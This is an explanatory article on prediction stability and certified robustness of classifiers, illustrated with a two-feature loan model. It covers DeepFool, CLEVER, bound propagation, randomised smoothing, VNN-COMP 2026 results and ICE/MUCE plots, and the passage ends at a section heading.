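# Prediction stability in explainable AI: how far an input can change before its classification does

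## What it means for a prediction to be stable

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or reject. Developers usually build classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the model to past examples. Many of the resulting models, especially neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to tell by inspection why they assign an input to a particular class. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such models understandable. Much of its work examines individual predictions and the features, or measured properties of the input, that led to them.

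Prediction stability is the extent to which a predicted class stays the same when the input changes. This definition is adapted from an international standard, Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which defines stability as the "extent to which the output of a neural network remains the same" when its inputs change. The definition here covers only the predicted class, but it applies to any classifier. Inputs can vary even when nobody intends them to. ISO/IEC give the example of repeated scans of a patient, which never match exactly because the patient has shifted a little, the light in the room has changed or image processing has added noise.

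### Decision regions and a small loan model

A hypothetical bank uses a model with two features, income and debt, both in thousands. The model approves an application if its score, income minus twice the debt, is at least 20, and otherwise rejects it. Every income from 0 to 100 is equally likely, as is every debt from 0 to 50, and the two are independent. Real incomes and debts do not behave like this, but these assumptions let a reader check every figure by hand. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 scores 60 − 2 × 10 = 40, so the model approves the application with a margin of 20.

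Every possible application is a point in a rectangle with income along one edge and debt along the other. The approved points fill a triangle in one corner that covers 32% of the rectangle. This triangle is a decision region, the set of all inputs to which a classifier gives the same class. The rejected points form the other region. The border between two regions is the decision boundary, which here is the straight line where income equals 20 plus twice the debt.

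Most classifiers use too many features to plot, and their boundaries are curved. The region assigned to a class can also be split into separate pieces. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a two-feature version of the iris flower dataset, with one setting deliberately made extreme, and got two small regions that contained no training examples. An input close to one of these regions is also close to a boundary that has no botanical basis.

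A perturbation is a change that someone makes to an input to see how the model responds. Cutting the applicant's income from 60 to 50 gives a score of 30 and leaves the approval in place. Raising the debt from 10 to 25 gives a score of 10 and a rejection. A black box is a model that outsiders can query but whose workings they do not use. Perturbing its inputs and recording the predictions is the main way to locate the boundary.

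### The question "How to still be this"

A rejected applicant will want to know what would have to change for the bank to approve them, and an approved applicant may want to know how much could change before they lost the approval. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) calls the first kind of question "How to be that" and the second "How to still be this". The first is about the changes, often the smallest, that would give an input a different prediction, and the second is about the permitted changes, often the largest, that would leave its prediction the same.

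The three researchers, all at IBM, derived the question "How to still be this" from existing explanation methods. They took an existing taxonomy of these methods, compared it with other surveys and sorted the methods by what a user would see: a description of the whole model, an explanation of one prediction, a display of how the prediction changes with the input, or a set of examples. They then matched each method to the user questions it could answer. Earlier research on context-aware computing had already supplied the questions How, Why, Why not and What if. The matching added two more, including "How to still be this". The question therefore entered the literature because algorithms could answer it, which doesn't establish how many people ask it.

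The interviews that followed do not settle how much users want this kind of explanation. Liao and colleagues spoke to 20 design practitioners working on IBM's AI products, for 45 to 60 minutes each, and showed them cards with typical user questions. The designers discussed whether their users asked these questions and, if time allowed, ranked the cards by priority. To save time, the researchers had merged some cards after a pilot, so "How to still be this" shared a card with "What if" and "How to be that". The shared card did not rank high, and only 3 of the 170 user questions that came up across the interviews belonged to it. Because the questions were merged, the ranking does not show how much interest each would have drawn alone. The designers were also speaking on behalf of users, and all of them worked for one company. Few commercial products offered explanations of this kind at the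 time, and the researchers thought demand might grow once people knew they were available. Some designers did see a use for them. For example, one imagined supply chain managers adjusting a recommendation and watching the effect on cost.

In a later project, described in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The participants produced 54 questions. All nine asked why the system would make a given prediction, and six asked how to lower a patient's risk. These two kinds of question were listed as priorities, along with questions about the training data and performance. "How to still be this" was not on the list, but it appears once in the only interview that the paper goes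 through question by question, where the participant asked what had happened in the unsuccessful cases among patients with the same risk profile. Staying in the same class is a bad outcome for these patients, and the participant was presumably asking which treatments fail to help.

So there is little documented demand from users. Developers have a more definite reason to care, because ISO/IEC recommend a stability criterion for any decision-making by a neural network, such as classification.

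*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) pairs the question of how far an input can change before its classification does with two methods. An anchor is a rule on some of the features under which the prediction stays the same with high probability. The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) looks for a smallest part of the input that yields the class on its own, and for a smallest addition that would change the class. The paper's table describes a suitable answer as features, feature ranges or rules that "could guarantee the same prediction", or as examples that differ from the input and still get the same outcome.

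The pairing deserves some caution. It first appeared in the 2021 paper, which offered it only as a suggestion and chose its methods from open-source toolkits. The 2020 taxonomy listed CEM under "Why", "Why not" and "How to be that", but not under "How to still be this". Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 chapter tests whether the two methods provide a guarantee, and a rule that holds with high probability seems weaker than a guarantee.

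### Four forms of answer

The applicant who asks what may change can get at least four sorts of reply.

The shortest description of stability is a single distance, such that no smaller change, in any direction, alters the class. Measured in a straight line, the point on the boundary nearest the applicant is an income of 56 with a debt of 18, about 8.9 units away. This figure depends on the distance measure and on treating a thousand of income and a thousand of debt as equally large steps. A distance covers every combination of changes at once, but it is pessimistic because it reflects only the direction in which the class changes soonest. The applicant's income could rise by 40 without threatening the approval, which the figure of 8.9 doesn't show.

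A range for each feature is easier to act on. Income can lie anywhere from 40 to 100 if debt stays at 10, and debt can lie anywhere from 0 to 20 if income stays at 60. But each range assumes that the other feature stays fixed, and an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 0. Ranges that hold jointly have to be narrower. An income of at least 50 with a debt of at most 15 works, since the lowest score within those ranges is exactly 20. So does an income of at least 60 with a debt of at most 20, or an income of at least 40 with a debt of at most 10. None of these three pairs of ranges contains another. Each extra thousand of room for debt reduces the room for income by two thousand, so the largest permitted change depends on how the size of a change is measured.

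An answer can also list features that guarantee the classification as long as they keep their present values, whatever values the other features take. This is useless to the approved applicant, who must hold both features fixed, because a debt of 30 would lead to rejection even with income at 60, and an income of 30 would do so even with debt at 10. The answer is more informative for someone with an income of 10, whose score cannot exceed 10 even with no debt, so income alone guarantees rejection. When there are hundreds of features, a short list of those that guarantee the classification can tell a person a good deal.

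Finally, the answer can be the probability that the class stays the same. This requires a perturbation distribution, which is a rule for drawing changed inputs at random. If the applicant's income stays at 60 and the debt is drawn uniformly from 0 to 50, the application is still approved in 40% of draws. If the debt stays at 10 and the income is drawn instead, it is approved in 60%. If both are drawn, the figure falls to 32%, which is the approval rate for the whole population and no longer depends on this applicant.

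### Every change, or most changes

A distance, a set of joint ranges and a list of fixed features can all carry a claim without exceptions. A probability below one admits exceptions from the start. Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and x′ for a changed one. The worst-case claim concerns a set S of changed inputs:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S.

The average-case claim concerns a distribution Q and a level τ, say 0.95:

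Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) ] ≥ τ, where x′ follows the distribution Q.

One counterexample refutes the worst-case claim. The average-case claim tolerates as many as it takes to make up a share of 1 − τ.

If the applicant's income and debt can each change by up to 10, income lies between 50 and 70 and debt between 0 and 20. The worst-case claim is false for this square because an income of 50 with a debt of 20 scores only 10, which is too low for approval. But the approval holds for 93.75% of points drawn uniformly from the square, so an average-case claim at the level 0.9 is true. If both features can change by only 5, the lowest score is 25 and the approval holds everywhere.

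The average-case figure depends heavily on the distribution. In a recession, incomes fall and debts rise. If the draws come only from that quarter of the square, with income between 50 and 60 and debt between 10 and 20, the classification survives 75% of them instead of 93.75%. The model and the applicant are the same, and the changes are no larger. Anyone who quotes such a percentage has to say which distribution the draws came from.

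If a prediction is stable in the worst case, meaning that no input in the set S changes the class, then its survival probability is 1 for every distribution confined to S. A survival probability of 1 under one distribution does not guarantee worst-case stability, because that distribution may give zero probability to the inputs in S that change the class. Testing a finite sample provides even weaker evidence, because it can miss rare changes. If one draw in a thousand changes the class, a test of 100 independent draws will miss the change about nine times out of ten.

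The 2023 ISO/IEC standard on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software, sets a strict requirement for stability. A stability criterion for a classifier must establish whether a decision holds for every input in a stated domain, so a good result on a set of examples, such as the training data, is not enough. The criterion can be a yes-or-no question with a threshold or an open question, "what is the largest stable domain?" The open form is almost the same question as "How to still be this". The applicant's version is local because it starts from one input. An example of a local property in the standard is that a network which correctly recognises a car in an image should still recognise it after any rotation within 5 degrees. A global property has to hold over all possible inputs.

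According to ISO/IEC, a formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, and such methods can be hard to scale. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a companion document issued for comment as a draft of the third part, covers statistical methods. It describes stability as output that does not change "under specified perturbations on input". Its rationale for statistical methods is that nobody can exhaustively explore inputs with very many dimensions, but these methods can at least sample them widely. Under either approach, a claim that a prediction is stable is incomplete unless it specifies a set of input changes or a distribution over them.

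More stability is not always better. A model that approved every application would be perfectly stable but useless to a bank. ISO/IEC therefore recommend the criterion for domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout. The decision should change if the applicant's debt rises from 10 to 45, but not because of a rounding error in their stated income.

### Stable explanations and retrained models

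Researchers in explainable AI often use "stability" for a property of explanations. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, set out the usual measure, which they credit to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. It applies to explanations in the form of a list of numbers, one for each feature's contribution to the prediction. If e(x) is the explanation for x, the measure is the largest value of

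‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ that lie close to x and have the same predicted class. A high value means that the explanation swings a great deal for a small change of input. The condition on the class makes the difference from prediction stability plain: the measure leaves out every perturbation that changes the prediction, and those are the ones that matter to the loan applicant.

A prediction and its explanation can differ in stability. Suppose a method explains the loan model by its weights, 1 for income and −2 for debt. The explanation is identical for every applicant, so the ratio is zero and the explanation is perfectly stable. Yet an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 19.9, both in thousands, has a score of 20.2 and loses the approval if the debt grows by 200. An explanation can also be unstable when the prediction is stable. If an input is deep inside a region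 but midway between two stretches of boundary, an explanation that gives the nearest input of another class can switch from one side to the other after a tiny change.

Laugel and colleagues concluded from such cases in 2019 that the notion of a stable explanation "still lacks a proper definition". Neighbouring inputs may get different explanations because of the shape of the decision boundary rather than a fault in the explanation method, and a method that gave every input the same explanation, however wrong, would get a perfect score. In response to a related problem, Agarwal and colleagues argued that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, and proposed measures that compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal representations or output scores.

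Retraining changes the model, so a prediction can change even when the input stays the same. If the bank retrains its model on new data and the threshold rises from 20 to 45, the applicant's score of 40 is no longer enough, although neither income nor debt has changed. The distances, ranges and probabilities calculated above apply only to the old model. For networks that keep learning while in use, the ISO/IEC draft would require developers to reassess the updated network on both the new data distribution and the previous one.

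## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

The robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input of another class. For a classifier f and an input x, it is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that changes the predicted class:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, which turns a list of changes, one for each feature, into a single size. Researchers mostly use three norms. The Euclidean or L2 norm is the straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any one feature, so a limit of 5 lets every feature move by up to 5 at the same time. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

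The loan applicant, with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, scores 20 more than the bank requires. How far away the boundary lies depends on the norm:

| Norm | Nearest point on the boundary | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | income 56, debt 18 | 20/√5 ≈ 8.94 |
| L∞ | income 53.33, debt 16.67 | 20/3 ≈ 6.67 |
| L1 | income 60, debt 20 | 20/2 = 10 |

In a linear model like this one, the radius is the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the score can fall per unit of distance. If income falls and debt rises by the same amount t, the score falls by 3t, which gives the 3 in the L∞ row. Under the L1 norm, a one-unit rise in debt adds the same distance as a one-unit fall in income but lowers the score by twice as much, so the shortest route changes only the debt. The √5 in the L2 row is the length of the weight vector (1, −2). An application exactly on the boundary still passes, so the rejection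 comes just beyond these distances.

Changing the units also changes the radius. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds and left income in thousands, the L2 radius would be 19.6 and the nearest boundary point would be an income of 40.8 thousand with a debt of 10.4 thousand. The applicant and the model are the same, but the main danger now appears to be a fall in income rather than a rise in debt. If the bank instead divided each feature by its full range, 100 for income and 50 for debt, the nearest point would be an income of 50 with a debt of 15. Images largely avoid this problem because all pixels share one scale. When features differ in kind, as with age, income and number of bank accounts, somebody has to decide how many years are equivalent to a thousand of income.

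### Upper bounds from searching

Most models have no formula for the radius, so people search for it. Any changed input that the model classifies differently sets an upper limit on the radius. Raising the applicant's debt from 10 to 25 leads to a rejection, so the radius is at most 15, and a better search may lower that limit.

An adversarial example is an input that has been perturbed so that its predicted class changes. Researchers usually look for perturbations too small for a person to notice. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a fast algorithm for finding them. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current input, moves the input to the nearest point on the approximate boundary, and repeats from there until the class changes. If there are several classes, each step moves toward the one whose approximate boundary is nearest. The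 algorithm then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The approximation is exact for the loan model, so the first step lands on an income of 56 and a debt of 18. The enlargement moves the applicant to 55.92 and 18.16, where the score is 19.6 and the bank rejects the application.

On GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the size of the image, both measured in the L2 norm. The fast gradient sign method, an earlier technique that takes a single step, needed 4.7%, which would make the network look about 25 times more robust. Part of the gap arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the older method one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

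DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either, so its result is only an upper limit. A user who wants to know how far an input can safely move needs a lower limit, a distance within which no perturbation changes the class. A search that finds no adversarial example does not establish a lower limit, because a better search might succeed. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that attackers can usually adapt to defences supported only by experiments. A certificate is a proven lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary, or one that holds with a stated probability.

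### Limiting how fast the score can change

If a score is 20 above the threshold and can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the class cannot change within a distance of 20/L. The smallest such L is the score's Lipschitz constant. The loan score has a constant slope, with L = √5 under the L2 norm, so the bound equals the true radius, 8.94.

A neural network typically computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding bound:

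r(x) ≥ min over j ≠ c of [s_c(x) − s_j(x)] / L_j.

Here c is the predicted class, s_c and s_j are the scores of c and a rival j, and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between them. The gap between the scores is easy to read off the network, but L_j is hard to compute. A network may be much steeper in some distant part of the input space than it is near x, and a constant that covers the whole space then gives a radius too small to be useful. The steepest slope within a ball of radius R around x is a better choice, although the certificate then cannot extend beyond R. But a standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values, far too many to search the ball exhaustively.

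Weng and colleagues' method, CLEVER, estimates the steepest slope from a sample. In their experiments it drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, computed the slope at each point and kept the largest value from each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes the distributions such values can follow. CLEVER fits one of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, to the batch maxima and uses its finite upper end as the estimate of L_j. The score is the gap divided by this estimate.

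The score estimates a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary but does not guarantee one. Weng and colleagues compared it with the distances of adversarial examples that existing attacks had found for 100 ImageNet images. For a network called Inception-v3, the L2 score was larger than the distance of a known adversarial example, and therefore wrong as a lower bound, in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on which class the attack aimed for. The excess was fairly small, and the rate was at most 4% for the other two networks and zero under the L∞ norm. These counts include only the errors that two attacks exposed, so the true rates could be higher.

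Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking occurs when the slopes around an input give little sign of a nearby boundary. As an extreme case, suppose the bank's model gave every approved application a score of 100 and every rejected one a score of 0, with a threshold of 50. The decisions would stay the same, but the score would be flat except for a jump at the boundary. Every sampled slope would be zero, so CLEVER would return the largest radius its settings allow, even for an applicant right next to the boundary. The theorem does not apply to a score that jumps, but the sampled slopes would contain no evidence of the jump.

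A follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), adapted the method to networks whose input processing has no usable slope, as in some masking defences. It also derived a new guarantee for scores that can be differentiated twice, but it again estimated an unknown quantity by sampling, so the result is still an estimate. CLEVER can be useful for comparing networks or spotting a weak attack, but an applicant should not rely on it as a guarantee.

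### Propagating bounds and splitting cases

Verification tools start from a set of allowed inputs and calculate what the network could output for any of them. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a very small neural network that makes the same decisions. One unit outputs the loan score if it is positive and zero otherwise. A second outputs the amount by which the score exceeds 50, or zero if it doesn't. The network subtracts the second output from the first and approves the application if the result is at least 20.

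If income and debt can each change by up to 6, the loan score lies between 22 and 58. The first unit's output therefore also lies between 22 and 58, and the second's lies between 0 and 8. Subtracting the second unit's highest value from the first's lowest gives 22 − 8 = 14. This is below 20, so the calculation does not prove that the approval holds. It does not disprove it either, because the second unit outputs 8 only when the first outputs 58, so the values 22 and 8 cannot occur together.

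Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination. If the loan score is at most 50, the second unit outputs zero and the result is at least 22. If the score is above 50, the first unit outputs at least 50 and the second at most 8, so the result is at least 42. The network approves in both cases, which proves that the L∞ radius is at least 6. The true radius is 6.67, and a tool could get closer to it by repeating the calculation with larger changes.

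Practical tools pass linear bounds through the network as well as fixed intervals, which preserves some of the connection between units and makes the bounds tighter. They split units into separate cases only when the bounds are inconclusive, because each split can double the number of cases and a large network has many units to split. Stopping before splitting is faster but may fail to certify predictions that are in fact stable, while continuing to split will in principle determine whether any prediction is stable, given enough time.

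### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It builds a new classifier from the old one by adding random noise to the input many times and returning the class that the original model predicts most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every feature. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within an L2 distance of

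R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

p_A is the probability of the most common class among the noisy copies, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With two classes the formula shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If the noise in the loan example has a standard deviation of 10, the model approves 81.4% of the noisy copies. On a normal curve, 81.4% corresponds to 0.894 standard deviations, and 10 × 0.894 is 8.94, the same radius as before. The match is exact because the model is linear. The proof shows that, among all models with the observed share of approvals, a shift of a given length lowers that share most for a linear model whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. For any other model, the true radius of the smoothed classifier may be larger, but the class probabilities alone are not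 enough to certify a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For the loan, this procedure would typically certify a radius of about 8.8, or about 7.5 with only 1,000 copies. The number of copies needed rises steeply for large radii. Certifying a radius of 4σ at this level of confidence takes around 100,000 copies, even if all of them get the same class.

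The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original model can be far less stable. Suppose a fault made the bank's model reject everyone with an income between 59.4 and 59.6. The applicant, at 60, would be only 0.4 away from a rejection. Very few noisy copies would land in such a narrow strip, so the share of approvals would drop by less than one percentage point and smoothing would still certify a radius of about 8.7. That radius is correct for the smoothed classifier, which approves people in the strip, but far too large for the model the bank actually uses. To benefit from the certificate, the bank would have to use the smoothed classifier for its decisions, which means running the model on many noisy copies of each application.

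Smoothing can also make predictions less accurate. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of the photographs correctly, including 49% with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Raising σ to 1.0 allowed 12% of the photographs to be certified at a radius of 3, but reduced overall accuracy to 44%. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that had been made to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) has since extended methods based on Lipschitz constants to the same dataset, with guarantees that do not depend on random sampling.

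### Verification results in 2026

Developers of verification tools compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

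The organisers and teams choose problems that will separate good tools from bad ones, so a success rate of 94% does not mean that the tools can certify 94% of predictions on ordinary inputs. The report's best evidence about that share comes from six image classifiers whose developers had trained them specifically to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN tried to verify the prediction for each of 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The radii are L∞ distances, so a radius of 2/255 means that every colour value in the image can change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

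| Test images and radius | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

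CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Even with pictures this small and networks designed for the purpose, about a fifth of the correct predictions in the first row have no certificate for a change that a viewer would hardly see. The networks trained for the larger radius of 8/255 are also much less accurate. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 classifies more images correctly than the standard one but has fewer certificates, and the tool ran out of time on more than twice as many images.

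The competition also included 60 problems from these six networks, with a deliberately high share of slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them. SuperSimple, a basic tool that propagates bounds without splitting cases, found 11 counterexamples but proved no predictions stable. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 99% of the problems. The computation needed to certify a prediction therefore depends heavily on the network.

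A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Three tools solved every problem for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and five inputs, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems had taken days when researchers first attempted them. The best tools also solved 20 of 21 problems on image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs could vary. Residual networks for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, were harder, and α,β-CROWN solved 80% of their problems. The team that proposed these problems had already removed the images that a simple method could verify. The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems used it, some of which perturb a single pixel.

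A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Computer rounding can change the result in some cases very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs of their positive results.

### What a single distance leaves out

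The radius measures the distance to the boundary only in the direction where the boundary is nearest, so even an exact radius describes a small part of the decision region. Under the L2 norm, the loan applicant's certificate covers a disc that makes up about 16% of the region where the bank approves applications.

The changes inside the disc may not be plausible either. On the scale that Cohen and colleagues used, an L2 radius of 1.0 allows a single pixel value to change by 255 steps or a thousand values to change by 8 each. Neither resembles the effect of moving a camera or dimming a light, which can change nearly every pixel by more than 8 steps without changing what the picture shows. In the loan example with noise of 10, about 16% of the noisy copies have a negative debt.

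Some of the 2026 competition problems describe more realistic changes. One set, MetaRoom, covers how a robot's view of a room changes when its camera moves or turns slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 predictions stable, but the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several tools solved all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs, but those proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network can produce. For a text benchmark called safeNLP, the developers converted reworded versions of a sentence into 30 numbers each and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The best tools found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 such boxes, though some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

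The radius also doesn't identify the features that matter. Suppose a second bank scores applicants by twice their income minus their debt and approves scores from 90. The same applicant scores 110 there, again 20 above the threshold, and has the same radius as at the first bank under all three norms. At the first bank, the approval survives a fall of 20 in income alone or a rise of 10 in debt alone, and at the second these limits are swapped. An applicant who knew only the radius could not tell whether to worry more about income or debt. The perturbation that DeepFool finds would help, since it is mostly a change in debt at the first bank and in income at the second, but it describes only one way to reach the boundary. Methods that prove a separate range for each feature give the applicant more to act on.

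## Drawing the regions where the classification stays the same

A drawing can show how far an input can change in many directions before its classification does, whereas the robustness radius measures this only in the direction where the boundary is nearest. But a page has two dimensions and most classifiers use far more features, so every drawing leaves out most of the possible changes to an input.

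### One feature at a time

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's output for one input changes as one feature varies. To draw the loan applicant's income curve, an analyst keeps the debt at 10, varies the income and plots the model's score at each value. This requires only predictions, so it works on a black box. The income curve rises in a straight line from a score of −20 at zero income to 80 at an income of 100, and reaches the approval threshold of 20 at an income of 40. The debt curve falls from 60 at zero debt to −40 at a debt of 50, and reaches the threshold at a debt of 20.

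As the first section showed, these two limits do not hold jointly. The scores on a coarse grid show why (approvals are in bold):

| Income | Debt 0 | Debt 10 | Debt 20 | Debt 30 | Debt 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **20** | 0 | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| 40 | **40** | **20** | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| 60 | **60** | **40** | **20** | 0 | −20 |
| 80 | **80** | **60** | **40** | **20** | 0 |
| 100 | **100** | **80** | **60** | **40** | **20** |

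The income curve is the column for a debt of 10, and the debt curve is the row for an income of 60. An income of 40 with a debt of 20 is on neither curve, and it scores 0. Each curve shows how far one feature can move if it alone uses the applicant's whole margin of 20, so moving both features to their limits lowers the score by twice the margin. In a linear model with ten features, moving all ten to their separate limits would change the score by ten times the margin. In the loan example, about 8% of the rectangle with incomes from 40 to 100 and debts from 0 to 20 leads to rejection.

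Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* to correct an older drawing, the partial dependence plot, which averages the curves of all the inputs in a dataset. They simulated data in which a feature raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it by the same amount for the rest, and fitted a model to 1,000 cases. The average curve was almost flat, as if the feature had no effect, while the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group. The average is misleading for the loan applicant too. The average debt is 25, so the average income curve reaches the threshold at an income of 70, which is 30 more than this applicant needs.

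When the ICE curves for a feature are parallel, that feature does not interact with the others, so its effect on the output is the same whatever values they take. Goldstein and colleagues use this as a visual test. The loan model's income curves are parallel, because an extra thousand of income always adds one point. But the class depends on where a curve crosses the threshold, and the other features shift that point even when they don't change the slope. Approval begins at an income of 40 for someone with a debt of 10 and at 60 for someone with a debt of 20. Parallel curves therefore do not guarantee that one-feature limits can be combined.

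The original method draws a curve for every case in a dataset, using feature values that occur in the data. *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods* (Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a single new input. This version stores only the minimum and maximum of each numerical feature and uses evenly spaced values between them, so a bank could draw an applicant's curve without access to other applicants' records. But a curve drawn in steps of one thousand would miss a fault as narrow as the earlier one between 59.4 and 59.6.

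### Several features at once

For two features, a grid like the one above shows the whole region at the chosen spacing. With more features, an analyst can draw a grid for each pair and hold the rest fixed, but a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. Checking pairs can also mislead in the same way as checking single features. Suppose the bank added a third feature, and that likely changes in income, debt and the new feature could each lower the applicant's score by 8 points. Any two of these changes would leave the approval in place, because the score would fall by 16 points and the applicant has 20 to spare, but all three would lower it by 24 and reverse the approval. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, because ten values for each of ten features require ten billion queries.

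Multivariate Conditional Expectation (MUCE), which Ruiz-España and colleagues proposed in the same paper, searches for harmful and helpful combinations instead of trying them all. The user chooses a feature of interest and sets an interval around the present value of each feature, called its stability range. In the experiments, this interval extended 5% of a numerical feature's full range to either side. The search for the lowest predicted probability then runs as follows:

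1. Starting from the input, MUCE changes each of the other features by a small step up or down, one at a time, and keeps the change that lowers the probability most. It typically repeats this up to five times.
2. It moves the feature of interest by one step, and again adjusts the other features from the lowest point found so far.
3. It continues in both directions until the feature of interest reaches the ends of its range.

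A matching search looks for the highest probability. The results form two curves, which show how low and how high the search could push the prediction at each value of the feature of interest. Two indices between 0 and 1 summarise the drawings:

stability = 1 − (highest − lowest probability on the ICE curve within the range)

uncertainty = average gap between the upper and lower MUCE curves

The uncertainty index also has separate versions for increases and decreases in the feature of interest.

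One example in the paper has the same structure as the loan applicant's problem. The researchers trained a model made of many decision trees on 400 artificial points with two features, F1 and F2, where one class forms a cross. For a point inside the cross, the stability index was 1.00 for F1 and 0.84 for F2, and varying either feature alone within its range did not change the class. Using MUCE, the researchers found that raising F1 by 0.22 and lowering F2 by 0.19 together made the probability drop sharply. The uncertainty index was 0.62 for increases in F1 and 0.60 for decreases in F2, but only 0.01 and 0.02 in the opposite directions.

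These indices measure changes in probability, which is not the same as prediction stability. If the model predicts a class whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 gives a stability index of 0.60, even though the predicted class stays the same. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 gives an index of 0.96, even though the predicted class changes.

The uncertainty index is also a poor guide to which feature matters. In a test on Californian housing data, the model predicted whether homes in a district were worth more than the median. For one district, five of the seven features had stability indices of at least 0.98, yet all five had an uncertainty index of 0.87. This is probably because the search changed the same influential features whichever feature was being examined. One of these was probably the district's income band, which had a stability index of only 0.35. The 5% limit did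 not apply to it, so the search could move the district to any of the five bands. MUCE also reports the changes behind its most extreme predictions, and these are more informative than the index.

MUCE takes the best small step each time, so it can get stuck. In the cross example, part of its curve for the highest probability lay below the plain ICE curve, which cannot happen if the search has found the true maximum. A small gap between the two curves therefore does not guarantee that the prediction is stable. Ruiz-España and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can try unrealistic combinations of values and does not yet handle images, sound or text.

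### Flat slices through images

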